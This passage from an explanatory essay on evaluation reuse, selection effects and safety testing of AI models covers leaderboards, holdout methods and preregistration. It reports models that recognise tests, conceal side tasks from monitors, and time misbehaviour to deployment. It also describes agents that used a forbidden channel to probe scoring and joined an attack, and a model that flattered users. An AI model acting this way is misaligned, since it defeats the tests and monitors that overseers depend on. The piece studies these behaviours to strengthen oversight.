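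Measurements can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an outside review, reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned testing more often than recent models, while results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic reports that mentions of testing were significantly more common than before and that the model's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behavior has been modest so far.

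System cards give less detail about how developers choose between candidates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes testing several checkpoints with safety training, several without it, and the final release candidate. Different checkpoints were better at different dangerous tasks, so Anthropic used the highest score from any of them to judge what the model could do. Using the highest score is cautious here, because if chance inflates it, the model looks more dangerous than it is.

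Comparing a model with its predecessors is less cautious. Anthropic judged the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 to be very low partly because it showed no new concerning properties and was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as very low risk. This kind of comparison can show that a model has become worse, but it can't reveal a fault that both models share.

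### Whether models can pass on purpose

To hide a disposition, a model would have to do so consistently, and models in 2025 were bad at a simple version of this. In the Subversion Strategy test, Anthropic told a model how many times it would run and that one run in ten would be a test. The model had to print "BACKDOOR" at least once in real use and never in a test. It had no memory between runs and no random number generator. No model succeeded in a deployment of more than 1,000 runs.

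With 1,000 runs, the best strategy is to print the word in about one run in 390, which succeeds about 70% of the time. If only one run in 1,000 were a test, the best strategy would succeed about 99% of the time. The models failed because they couldn't act at a chosen low rate, and a more capable model might overcome that. A model that could reliably tell tests from real use could also pass without relying on rare, random misbehavior, and the findings for Sonnet 5 suggest that models are getting closer to that ability.

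Hiding a plan may be harder when developers can read the model's reasoning. In another test, Anthropic asked Sonnet 4.5 to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When the model reasoned at length and the monitor could read that reasoning, it always revealed the side task. With its reasoning hidden, it succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for the previous best model. The model is told to misbehave in these tests, so they measure how well it can conceal a plan, not whether it is inclined to.

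A different objection is that pretraining matters more than either reward or testing. Mallen and Shlegeris largely accept this for current models. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the hacks that would earn extra reward, so their behavior stays close to what pretraining gave them. Mallen and Shlegeris treat selection like evidence in Bayes' rule, so it can raise the probability of a disposition that still remains unlikely. One reader objected that the large number of long-term goals that would lead to scheming is not evidence for scheming unless someone also shows that networks tend to learn such goals. Another thought the account leaves out one of the main influences on a capable model's aims, which is the model's own reflection on them.

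Testing may also mostly remove bad candidates, as in the earlier example, where the honest test eliminated the 39% of candidates that sought reward. Even under the assumptions most favorable to deployment-seekers, the 20 tests multiplied their odds relative to intended models by about eight, or three bits of selection, so a disposition that starts at one in a million would still be very unlikely. Repeated testing becomes dangerous in this way mainly when training has already made such a disposition fairly common, or when developers' patches teach it.

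## How far reused tests mislead in practice

The usual error bar on a test score is valid only if nobody used the test to choose the model. Developers who revise a model because of its scores break that condition, and in the worst case the scores soon become meaningless. Studies of reused tests have mostly found errors much smaller than the worst case. However, those studies looked at tests of skill, and there are reasons to expect larger errors in safety tests.

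### How many tasks a reused test needs

Suppose a test has *n* pass-or-fail tasks, picked at random from all the tasks the developers care about. For a model chosen without looking at the test, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of the score being off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). For this bound to be at most δ, the test needs at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tasks. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence (ε = δ = 0.05), that is about 740 tasks.

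Now suppose the developers get *k* pass-or-fail answers from the test, such as whether each new model beat the one before, and each answer affects what they train next. As with the 80 successive models counted earlier, the number of possible sequences doubles with each answer, to 2^*k*. If we fix how the developers would react, someone could in principle list the final model for every sequence before the test begins. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model on the list. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most 2^*k* times the limit for a single model, and it stays below δ if

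*n* ≥ (*k* ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

The number of tasks required rises from 740 to about 3,500 with 20 answers, and to 14,600 with 100. If the developers had planned 20 models before testing any of them, about 1,340 tasks would have been enough to test them all.

An exact score reveals more than a pass or a fail. A test with *n* tasks has *n* + 1 possible scores, so after 20 exact scores the same argument calls for about 43,500 tasks. (Some algorithms for protecting a test need far fewer, because they blur the answers.)

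A smaller test may mislead people. In 2015, Blum and Hardt described an attack that works roughly as follows. An attacker submits 100 lists of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and learns only whether each list scored above half. The attacker then reverses every list that scored below half and answers each question by majority vote. The resulting answers will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one.

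### What researchers found when they checked

Researchers had used the same image classification test sets for years, which made the field a natural place to look for such errors. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarizes the best-known check, by Recht and colleagues in 2019. They built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3–15% lower for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% lower for ImageNet.

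Those drops seem to have come mostly from small differences between the old and new images, rather than from years of reuse. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, and accuracy on the new images rose roughly in a straight line with accuracy on the old ones. If the later models' gains had come mainly from fitting the old test, their lead should have shrunk on the new one.

Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public test set. They found little evidence of severe overfitting.

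Both studies inferred the effect of reuse after the fact, but Fregonara and colleagues measured it directly by training 36,000 models on five small benchmarks. They ran 30 searches for each of eight network designs on each benchmark, and each search tried 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the seed. From each search, they picked the model that scored best on validation data and the one that scored best on the test, then compared the two models' test scores.

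| Benchmark | Extra points from tuning on the test | Searches with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.1–0.2 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.7–1.6 | 41% |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 1.0–1.6 | 13% |

When there was no gain, the reason was nearly always that the same settings won both times. The gain was statistically detectable for every design on every benchmark, but it was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Both methods ranked the eight designs identically on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 winners on 2,000 newly collected images. The two kinds of winner did about equally well, so tuning on the test set had inflated the reported score without picking a worse model.

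One study concludes that researchers should feel free to tune on a test set as long as they report doing so. That may be reasonable for one short random search. One network gave much the same result with 100 trials, but the study did not cover searches that use earlier results to choose later trials, or test sets that many groups reuse for years.

However, searching longer can leave a developer with worse settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed seven earlier studies, mostly of models that make predictions from tables of data. At any point in a search, the current favorite is the group of settings with the best validation score so far. In about 60% of the searches that found a noticeable improvement at some point, the final favorite did at least as well on the test as every earlier favorite. In about 10% of these searches, it did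 worse on the test than the first settings tried.

This rate ranged from almost zero in one study to more than 15% in others. Schneider and colleagues looked for the causes in 14,400 searches of 500 trials each. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 nearly halved the odds of any such loss. The odds were about five times as high for one flexible kind of model as for a simple linear one. They rose as a search went on but leveled off after roughly three-quarters of the trials.

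They also compared random search with two methods that use earlier results to choose the next settings. These adaptive methods made losses slightly more common, raising the odds by 9% and 21%, but the losses were about a quarter smaller. Adaptive selection of this kind is a risk in theory, but it did little damage here.

### Why the worst case is rare

The worst case requires a developer who uses every result to exploit the chance features of one test. Most developers try changes they expect to help in general, and the changes available to them are too coarse to target individual questions. The learning rate, for example, affects every weight in the network, so a developer can't use it to fix one question and leave the others alone.

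Candidates also tend to get the same questions right. Suppose a developer tests 20 models on 1,000 tasks, and each model would pass 80% of all possible tasks. If their scores varied independently, the highest would be about 2.4 points too high on average. If the scores correlated at 0.9, the excess would be only about 0.75 points. Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes mild overfitting to this similarity between models, and in their own searches one combination of settings often stood out regardless of the data.

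Blum and Hardt suggested another reason, that developers mostly react when a model clearly beats the previous best. Most test results then change nothing, so developers get useful answers from far fewer tests than they run.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this last protection can fail when a test has several criteria. Users who weigh the criteria differently get different rankings, so a model that is mediocre in one can set a record in another. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*, as it would if developers had planned every model in advance. But once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log *k*, the number of tasks needed grows with the square root of *k*, even with the best possible method of releasing results.

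They then attacked four real collections of language-model results with a version of Blum and Hardt's method. They built thousands of fake models, which passed each question to one of two real models at random, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. When the attacker could see an overall score only if it set a new record, the combined model came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. This rate rose to 95.2% when the attacker could see each submission's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one. On HELM Lite, a benchmark with ten tasks, it rose from 0.8% to 99.2%.

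These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than the number of models any developer of large models will train. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. Still, most of the reassuring evidence comes from tests with a single score, while language-model developers usually look at dozens of scores.

### Leaders that may not be the best

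The optimizer's curse can inflate a leaderboard's top score even if no developer has reused the test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller sets, they estimated that the published top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high.

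One of these benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 models on 500 software tasks. Two models shared first place with 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

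An error of that size can matter because the best model may often not come first. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) redrew the questions in data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download, and found that the reported winner was truly the best model only 0–58% of the time. A list had to include between 8 and 35 models to contain the best one with 95% confidence.

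*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* found a similar problem throughout an earlier version of the same leaderboard. In 391 of the 394 cases where one developer's model ranked just above another's, the lead was not statistically supported, even before allowing for hidden selection. The top model's lead was one of the three exceptions. Under one assumption about how similar a developer's private versions are, that lead would still be convincing if the developer had tried up to about 17 versions, but not if it had tried 27.

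When several models perform almost equally well, choosing the wrong one makes little difference to performance. But the models may differ in other ways, and which of those differences the chosen model has can be left to chance, as with D'Amour and colleagues' underspecified models.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which started a public argument about private testing. Many of its researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on Chatbot Arena. The researchers found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions and publish only the score of the one they chose. They also counted 10 versions from Google on the main leaderboard and another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

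The paper estimates the benefit by simulating a family of models with an average rating of 1200 and measuring how the highest rating rises with the number of versions. Its summary reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, but its main text reports about 50 points from 20. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The size of the gain therefore depends mainly on how much the simulated ratings vary.

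In a live experiment, they also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the organization that runs Arena, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the researchers chose the spread in the simulation arbitrarily, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It also said that any company may test as many versions as Arena has room for, under a policy published in March 2024. Its main argument was that people keep voting after a model's release, so any bias from picking a lucky version soon disappears. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain then shrinks toward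 zero. LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the score would be labeled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

LMArena is largely right about luck. With intervals as wide as those in the experiment, a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable, and publishing the better of two copies would raise the score by only about 6 points on average. If Arena pools new votes with the old ones, a version picked after 2,000 votes still keeps half of its lucky gain after another 2,000. Rating the released model on new votes alone would remove that gain at once.

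New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from appealing to Arena's voters. The two different versions were 38 points apart, more than twice the gap that chance would typically produce with confidence intervals that wide, so voters probably did prefer one of them. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true as long as what voters like is a good guide to quality, which it may not be. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users also did well when users compared it with the old model.

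The two sides also disagree about training on data from Arena. The researchers fine-tuned models on different mixtures and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so this result does not show how such training would affect a rating based on human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a great deal on one style of question without improving much elsewhere.

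### Whether safety tests hold up as well

None of these studies measured the reuse of a safety test. Safety tests are often small and noisy, and the behavior they test for may be rare.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the noise can matter. The researchers trained three new versions of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse more harmful requests. They trained one with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and another with evolution strategies (ES), which makes random changes to the weights and moves toward the ones that score well. They trained the third with their own method, ESPG, which adds a pull back toward the original weights.

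They gave each model the same 200 harmful requests, collected one answer to each, and had a language model mark the unsafe answers. Then they repeated the evaluation with the same checkpoints and recorded settings. Finally, they ran a larger evaluation with eight answers per request.

| Model | Unsafe, first run | Unsafe, second run | Unsafe, eight answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
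| GRPO | 10.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| ES | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| ESPG | 5.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

In the first run, the GRPO version gave unsafe answers 3 percentage points more often than the original. In the second, it gave them 5.5 points less often (4.5 in the table, which uses the majority of five gradings for that run). A developer who had run only the second evaluation would have picked the GRPO version as the safest of the four. In the larger evaluation, it was no safer than the original, with a difference of 0.2 points and a 95% interval from 1.9 points better to 1.6 points worse. That evaluation generated answers more randomly, which may be why its rates of unsafe answers are higher overall.

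In the two small runs, the models always chose the most likely next token, so the answers should have been the same both times, but at most one in 100 was. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences on the graphics chips, which can change one token partway through an answer and so change the text after it. The judge was not the cause, since its grades were consistent on nearly 99% of answers when it graded them five times. Grading the same answers repeatedly would not have revealed the problem.

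Random variation in models' answers weakens one of the reasons why overfitting is usually mild. The choice of test questions raises or lower similar models' scores together, but this variation affects each model's score separately. Chang and colleagues had to correct for it when they compared models' weaknesses, even with 20 answers per prompt.

Small errors matter more when the behavior being measured is rare. Suppose 20 candidates each misbehave on 1% of prompts, and the developer tests them on 200 prompts. Each candidate has a 13% chance of a perfect score, and if their results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 will get a perfect score. The developer could then report a failure rate of zero. An error of one percentage point would hardly matter on a coding benchmark, but here it means the developer has missed all of the misbehavior.

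The sample-size argument also applies to a test that a model must pass with no failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 prompts if the test is new. If 20 earlier pass-or-fail answers from the same test have influenced the model, the number rises to about 16,900. Latif and colleagues kept their 200 requests out of training but had already checked earlier experimental versions on them, so their test was not new either.

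Safety rankings also seem unlikely to hold up under a change of questions as well as image rankings did. Latif and colleagues reworded a set of harmful requests in 20 styles, including slang, persuasive appeals, translations and ciphers. On the original wording, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of requests, the lowest rate of nine models and below GPT-5.5's 17.0%. Averaged over the 20 styles, it complied with 32.8%, and four models had lower rates, including GPT-5.5 at 13.4%. On the persuasive appeals alone, the rates were 82.8% for Qwen and 17.0% for GPT-5.5. The original wording may have been tested under slightly different settings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

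Reuse did not cause this failure, because a brand-new test with the original wording would have missed it too. To isolate the effect of reuse, researchers could repeat Recht and colleagues' experiment on a popular safety test. They would write new requests the same way as the old ones, give both sets to models from before and after the test became popular, and collect many answers per request. If the newer models' advantage over the older ones was smaller on the new requests, developers had probably been fitting the test.

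## Holdouts, preregistration and outside evaluators

A holdout is a test that developers keep out of both training and development choices. It loses some of its value each time its result changes a decision, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a finished model fails a secret test, and then a second model passes it. Neither model has trained on the questions, but the developer releases the second one because it happened to pass. Developers can slow this loss by letting less information out of the test.

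### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed a holdout that can answer a great many questions while revealing very little about its contents. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The developer can study a separate training set freely and ask about any average between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. Thresholdout handles each question as follows:

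1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training-set figure.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure plus random noise and subtracts one from a budget.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a model scores 82% on the training set and 80% on the holdout. The developer sees 82% and learns only that the holdout score is close. If the model had scored 95% on the training set, the developer would see a score close to 80% and know that the model had overfitted. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so a developer can't work out the exact holdout score by adjusting a model until the answer changes.

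The noise provides differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Under this standard, replacing any one example in the holdout barely changes the probability of any answer. A developer who can't tell whether an example is in the holdout can't tailor a model to it. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions a developer can ask then grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that count against the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

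The proof requires far more data than a typical safety test has. For 20 questions, a budget of one, and answers accurate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, its formulas require about 4.5 million examples. The researchers didn't intend those settings for direct use, and their experiment used settings that the proof doesn't cover.

That experiment had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin flip, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst found the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a model. With an ordinary holdout, the model appeared to be more than 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points. When the researchers made 20 of the measurements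 weakly informative, the analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

A language-model developer rarely has a training-set score comparable to a test score. The proof allows any other estimate in its place, so the developer could use the score on a public practice test. The developer would study failures on the practice test and use the protected test only to check that improvements carry over. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar division for scientists, who would look for hypotheses in one dataset and confirm them on a protected one before publishing.

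Dwork and colleagues also proposed SparseValidate, a simpler method that needs no noise. It answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout, such as whether a model falls short of some accuracy, but stops after a fixed number of failures. If most checks succeed, developers learn little about the holdout from the answers. A hundred checks with at most three failures have only 166,751 possible outcomes, which is about 17 bits instead of 100. By the earlier formula, the test then needs about 3,100 tasks, compared with 14,600 if any sequence of answers is possible.

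### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements. It stores the lowest error rate reported so far. If a new model's error on the hidden data is lower than this record by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard reports the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step, and stores it as the new record. Otherwise it repeats the old record, so the developer can't tell whether the new model was nearly as good or far worse.

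With a step of one percentage point, the record can improve only about a hundred times, however many models people submit. This is why the Ladder can accept unlimited submissions. After *k* submissions to a test with *n* tasks, its worst-case error grows like the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, while a leaderboard that publishes exact scores can be wrong by about the square root of *k*/*n*. Ignoring constants, the two errors are about equal on a 1,000-task test after 20 submissions. After 1,000 submissions, the exact scores could be worthless, while the Ladder's worst-case error would be around 0.19. The Ladder protects mainly against large numbers of submissions, and a developer who tests 20 models gains little from its guarantee.

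The step size is awkward to choose, so Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets it automatically. A new model must beat the record by more than one standard error of the difference between the two models. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs, the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm when there is little overfitting to prevent. The evidence that it helps comes from simulated attacks, in which its scores stayed close to the models' true performance while those from Kaggle's usual method drifted away.

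The guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten teams at one company would cause the same problem if they kept separate records on the same test and shared what they learned.

The fixed-step Ladder also works poorly for rare failures. Once the best recorded failure rate is 1%, a step of one percentage point leaves no room to record further improvement.

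### Accept or reject

A stricter approach is to release no scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, REUSE, for self-improving agents, which are programs that repeatedly propose changes to an AI system, test them and keep the ones that seem to work. The agent learns only which proposed change the test accepted, if any, but it can study separate development data without limit.

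In each round, REUSE compares every candidate with the current system on the same hidden tasks. It ignores the tasks on which both succeed or both fail. On the rest, a candidate that is no better than the current system should win at most half the time. REUSE calculates the probability that a fair coin, flipped once for each of these tasks, would land heads at least as often as the candidate wins. The candidate qualifies only if that probability is below a limit. If several candidates qualify, REUSE accepts the one with the largest measured improvement.

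The limit has to allow for everything the agent might have learned from earlier decisions. REUSE does this by counting histories. If the agent proposes *K* candidates per round, and *p* of the first *t* − 1 rounds ended in an acceptance, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* possible histories, where C counts the ways to choose those rounds. As in the earlier sample-size argument, each history determines the next candidates without reference to the hidden tasks, so testing any one of them is an ordinary, valid test. REUSE starts with an overall error budget, α, and gives each possible comparison the share

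α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)].

All the shares together add up to no more than α.

Suppose α is 5%, the agent proposes eight candidates per round, and each share is split equally between the test and an estimate of the improvement's size. In the first round, a candidate that differs from the current system on 100 tasks must win 67 of them. By round 100, after three acceptances, there are about 80 million possible histories, and a candidate must win 89 of 100.

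With probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on the kind of task the test samples. This guarantee holds only if the hidden tasks influence the agent solely through the decisions to accept or reject changes. It no longer holds if a developer reads transcripts from the hidden tasks to find out why a candidate failed.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one problem, improving a program that classifies forest cover. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole process 30 times. They used another 50,000 examples to check whether accepted changes had helped. The table shows four of the eight rules they compared, with 2,000 hidden examples.

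| Rule for accepting a change | Final improvement (points) | Accepted per run | Accepted but no real improvement (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| A 5% significance test each time | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Error budget split evenly over all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

The worst rule, which isn't in the table, accepted 89 changes that didn't help, or 20.7% of its total. Yet taking the highest score ended with the same accuracy as REUSE, so the mistaken acceptances did almost no damage to accuracy. This fits the evidence that reusing a test of skill usually does little harm. A useless change could matter more if it also altered the system's behavior in ways the test didn't measure. Sun and colleagues leave the control of safety to future work.

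The experiment also doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. Splitting the error budget evenly doesn't account for what the agent learns from earlier decisions, yet it produced no mistaken acceptances either. It improved accuracy less than REUSE because it was too strict at the start, when large improvements were still available. REUSE's limit in the first round is about 25 times looser. With 10,000 hidden examples, the even split nearly matched REUSE, improving accuracy by 6.90 points compared with 7.19.

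### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

Many projects are too small for these systems, but they can still keep model selection separate from evaluation. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained add-ons that make a language model describe hidden behavior it learned in fine-tuning, such as switching to French when a secret word appears. They saved eight checkpoints of each add-on but had only one set of 100 questions, which they needed both to choose a checkpoint and to report how well it worked.

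They split the questions at random into two halves of 50, chose the checkpoint that did best on one half, and checked its score on the other. They did this 200 times and took the checkpoint that won most often as the procedure's choice. The scores on the halves not used for selection came within 0.003 of the published scores, which use all 100 questions.

Some of that agreement is automatic. If the same checkpoint wins nearly every split, averaging its scores over many random halves gives its score on the full set. Fixing a single split in advance and publishing only the score from the half not used for selection would be a cleaner check, but a less precise one. At a 66% success rate, a 95% interval is about 13 points either way with 50 questions and 9 with 100.

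For one of the seven hidden behaviors, Kutsyk and Zieliński overrode the procedure. The model had learned to add poison to fish recipes, and the procedure chose the checkpoint from step 125 in 156 of the 200 splits. They kept the one from step 25 because it described the behavior in more general terms. Readers can judge this decision because the paper discloses it. The paper also shows that the rejected checkpoint scored within a point of the one they kept, so the choice didn't inflate their result.

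### Fixing the rules in advance

Scientists preregister a study by recording, before they see any data, what they will measure and how they will analyze it. A developer could do the same for a release test by setting the tests, the pass marks, the number of attempts, and the response to failure in advance.

Fixing the tests, the pass mark, the number of attempts and the response to a failure in advance closes off four ways to turn a failure into a pass. Without a fixed list of tests, a developer can report only the ones that went well. Without a fixed pass mark, a developer can decide that a failure rate of 1.4% is acceptable after seeing it. The number of attempts matters because each one is another chance to pass by luck. If five bad candidates each have an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. And if nobody has decided beforehand what happens after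 a failure, the people who most want to release the model will decide.

A preregistered plan might say that the developer will run three named tests once on the final checkpoint, and that the model must fail fewer than 1% of prompts on each. If the model misses that threshold, the developer may submit two more candidates, each tested on new questions, and must then stop and publish an explanation. The plan doesn't have to reveal the questions, so the developer can publish it without spoiling the tests.

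OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does part of this. It defines in advance levels of dangerous capability and what must happen at each. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach that level, and concluded that it did after further evaluations. The extra testing led to stricter treatment, as the framework required.

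The framework is firmer about how to respond to a capability level than about how to measure it. OpenAI describes the Critical level in words, as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone still has to decide whether a set of results meets that description. Capability thresholds also create a different incentive from alignment tests. A developer wants a capable model, so a high capability result normally leads to more safeguards, whereas a poor alignment result leads to another round of training and testing.

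OpenAI's plans for alignment leave more undecided. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait while smaller runs established "more evidence of alignment". That statement doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or limit the number of smaller runs. OpenAI later proposed shared safety checks for all leading developers, starting with how well people can monitor a model. According to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

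### Safety cases and release reviews

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities are harder to predict in AI than in aircraft.

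OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for public release it adds protections against misuse. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

These reviews control when a model moves forward, but they don't by themselves limit selection. A developer can write a safety case after seeing the results and include whichever evidence supports it. A reviewer who sees one passing model can't tell whether it was the first candidate or the twenty-first. In the earlier example with a shared difficulty, that difference cut the chance that the model was aligned from 50% to 12%. A safety case would be more informative if the developer had to list every candidate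 it tested, every safety test it ran, and every change it made after a failure.

Reviewers are more useful if they can say no. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that watches OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had often requested more data before its final review. Requests for data add less selection if they are for tests that the developers haven't already used to improve the model.

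### What outside evaluators report back

An outside evaluator can keep its questions secret and count how many times a developer submits a model. How much this helps depends on what the evaluator reports and when.

The system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the findings of the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research on the model. Anthropic therefore had the findings before release, when it could still have changed the model. Their detail also gave Anthropic far more information than a pass or fail result would have.

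Withholding detailed findings makes it harder for a developer to fix real faults. An evaluator could reduce this problem by dividing its tests into two sets, explaining every failure in the first and returning only a pass or fail on the second. If the developer revised the model and resubmitted it, the second set would show whether the improvement extended beyond the failures the developer had read about. Without some arrangement like this, a developer who can revise and resubmit is using the outside test as validation data.

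Findings that arrive after a model's release can't influence the choice of that model, which makes them more trustworthy but less useful for stopping the model. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two versions of Astra, both already in use, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said the result supported the Critical rating that OpenAI had given both versions, so its report served as a check on OpenAI's judgment.

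METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also worked after the fact, investigating a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Rules about what an evaluator may tell a developer don't protect a test if the models taking it can get that information themselves.

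### When the final test fails

When a large model fails its final test, the developer has already paid for the training and may have announced a release date, so they are under strong pressure to fix the fault and run the test again. The second result is less informative than the first because the developer now knows something about what the test contains. Using new questions for each attempt removes the advantage of having seen the old ones and makes a lucky pass independent of the earlier results. But each attempt is still another chance to pass by luck, so a preregistered limit on attempts matters even when the questions are new.

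New questions also don't help if they miss the same faults. Suppose a badly behaved model has a 30% chance of passing each of two tests, one public and one private. If the results are independent, it has a 9% chance of passing both. If the private test is more questions in the same style, the chance could be as high as 30%, and the private test would add nothing. Latif and colleagues' results with reworded requests suggest how much a test in a single style can miss. A private test can also fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

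Different kinds of evidence are less likely to miss the same problems than different sets of test questions are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who actively search for bad behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI gave a few of its staff a model built for very long tasks, monitoring revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Those tests cover a gap in the old ones, but they became validation data as soon as OpenAI used them to improve the model.

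## Automated research agents and the growth of selection

Most rules for protecting a test assume that people think up each new candidate, which takes time. AI agents can now do this work. An agent proposes a change to the training recipe, trains a model, reads its score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again, sometimes within the hour. Automation makes the outer loop faster and could also make selection much stronger.

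### How an agent runs the outer loop

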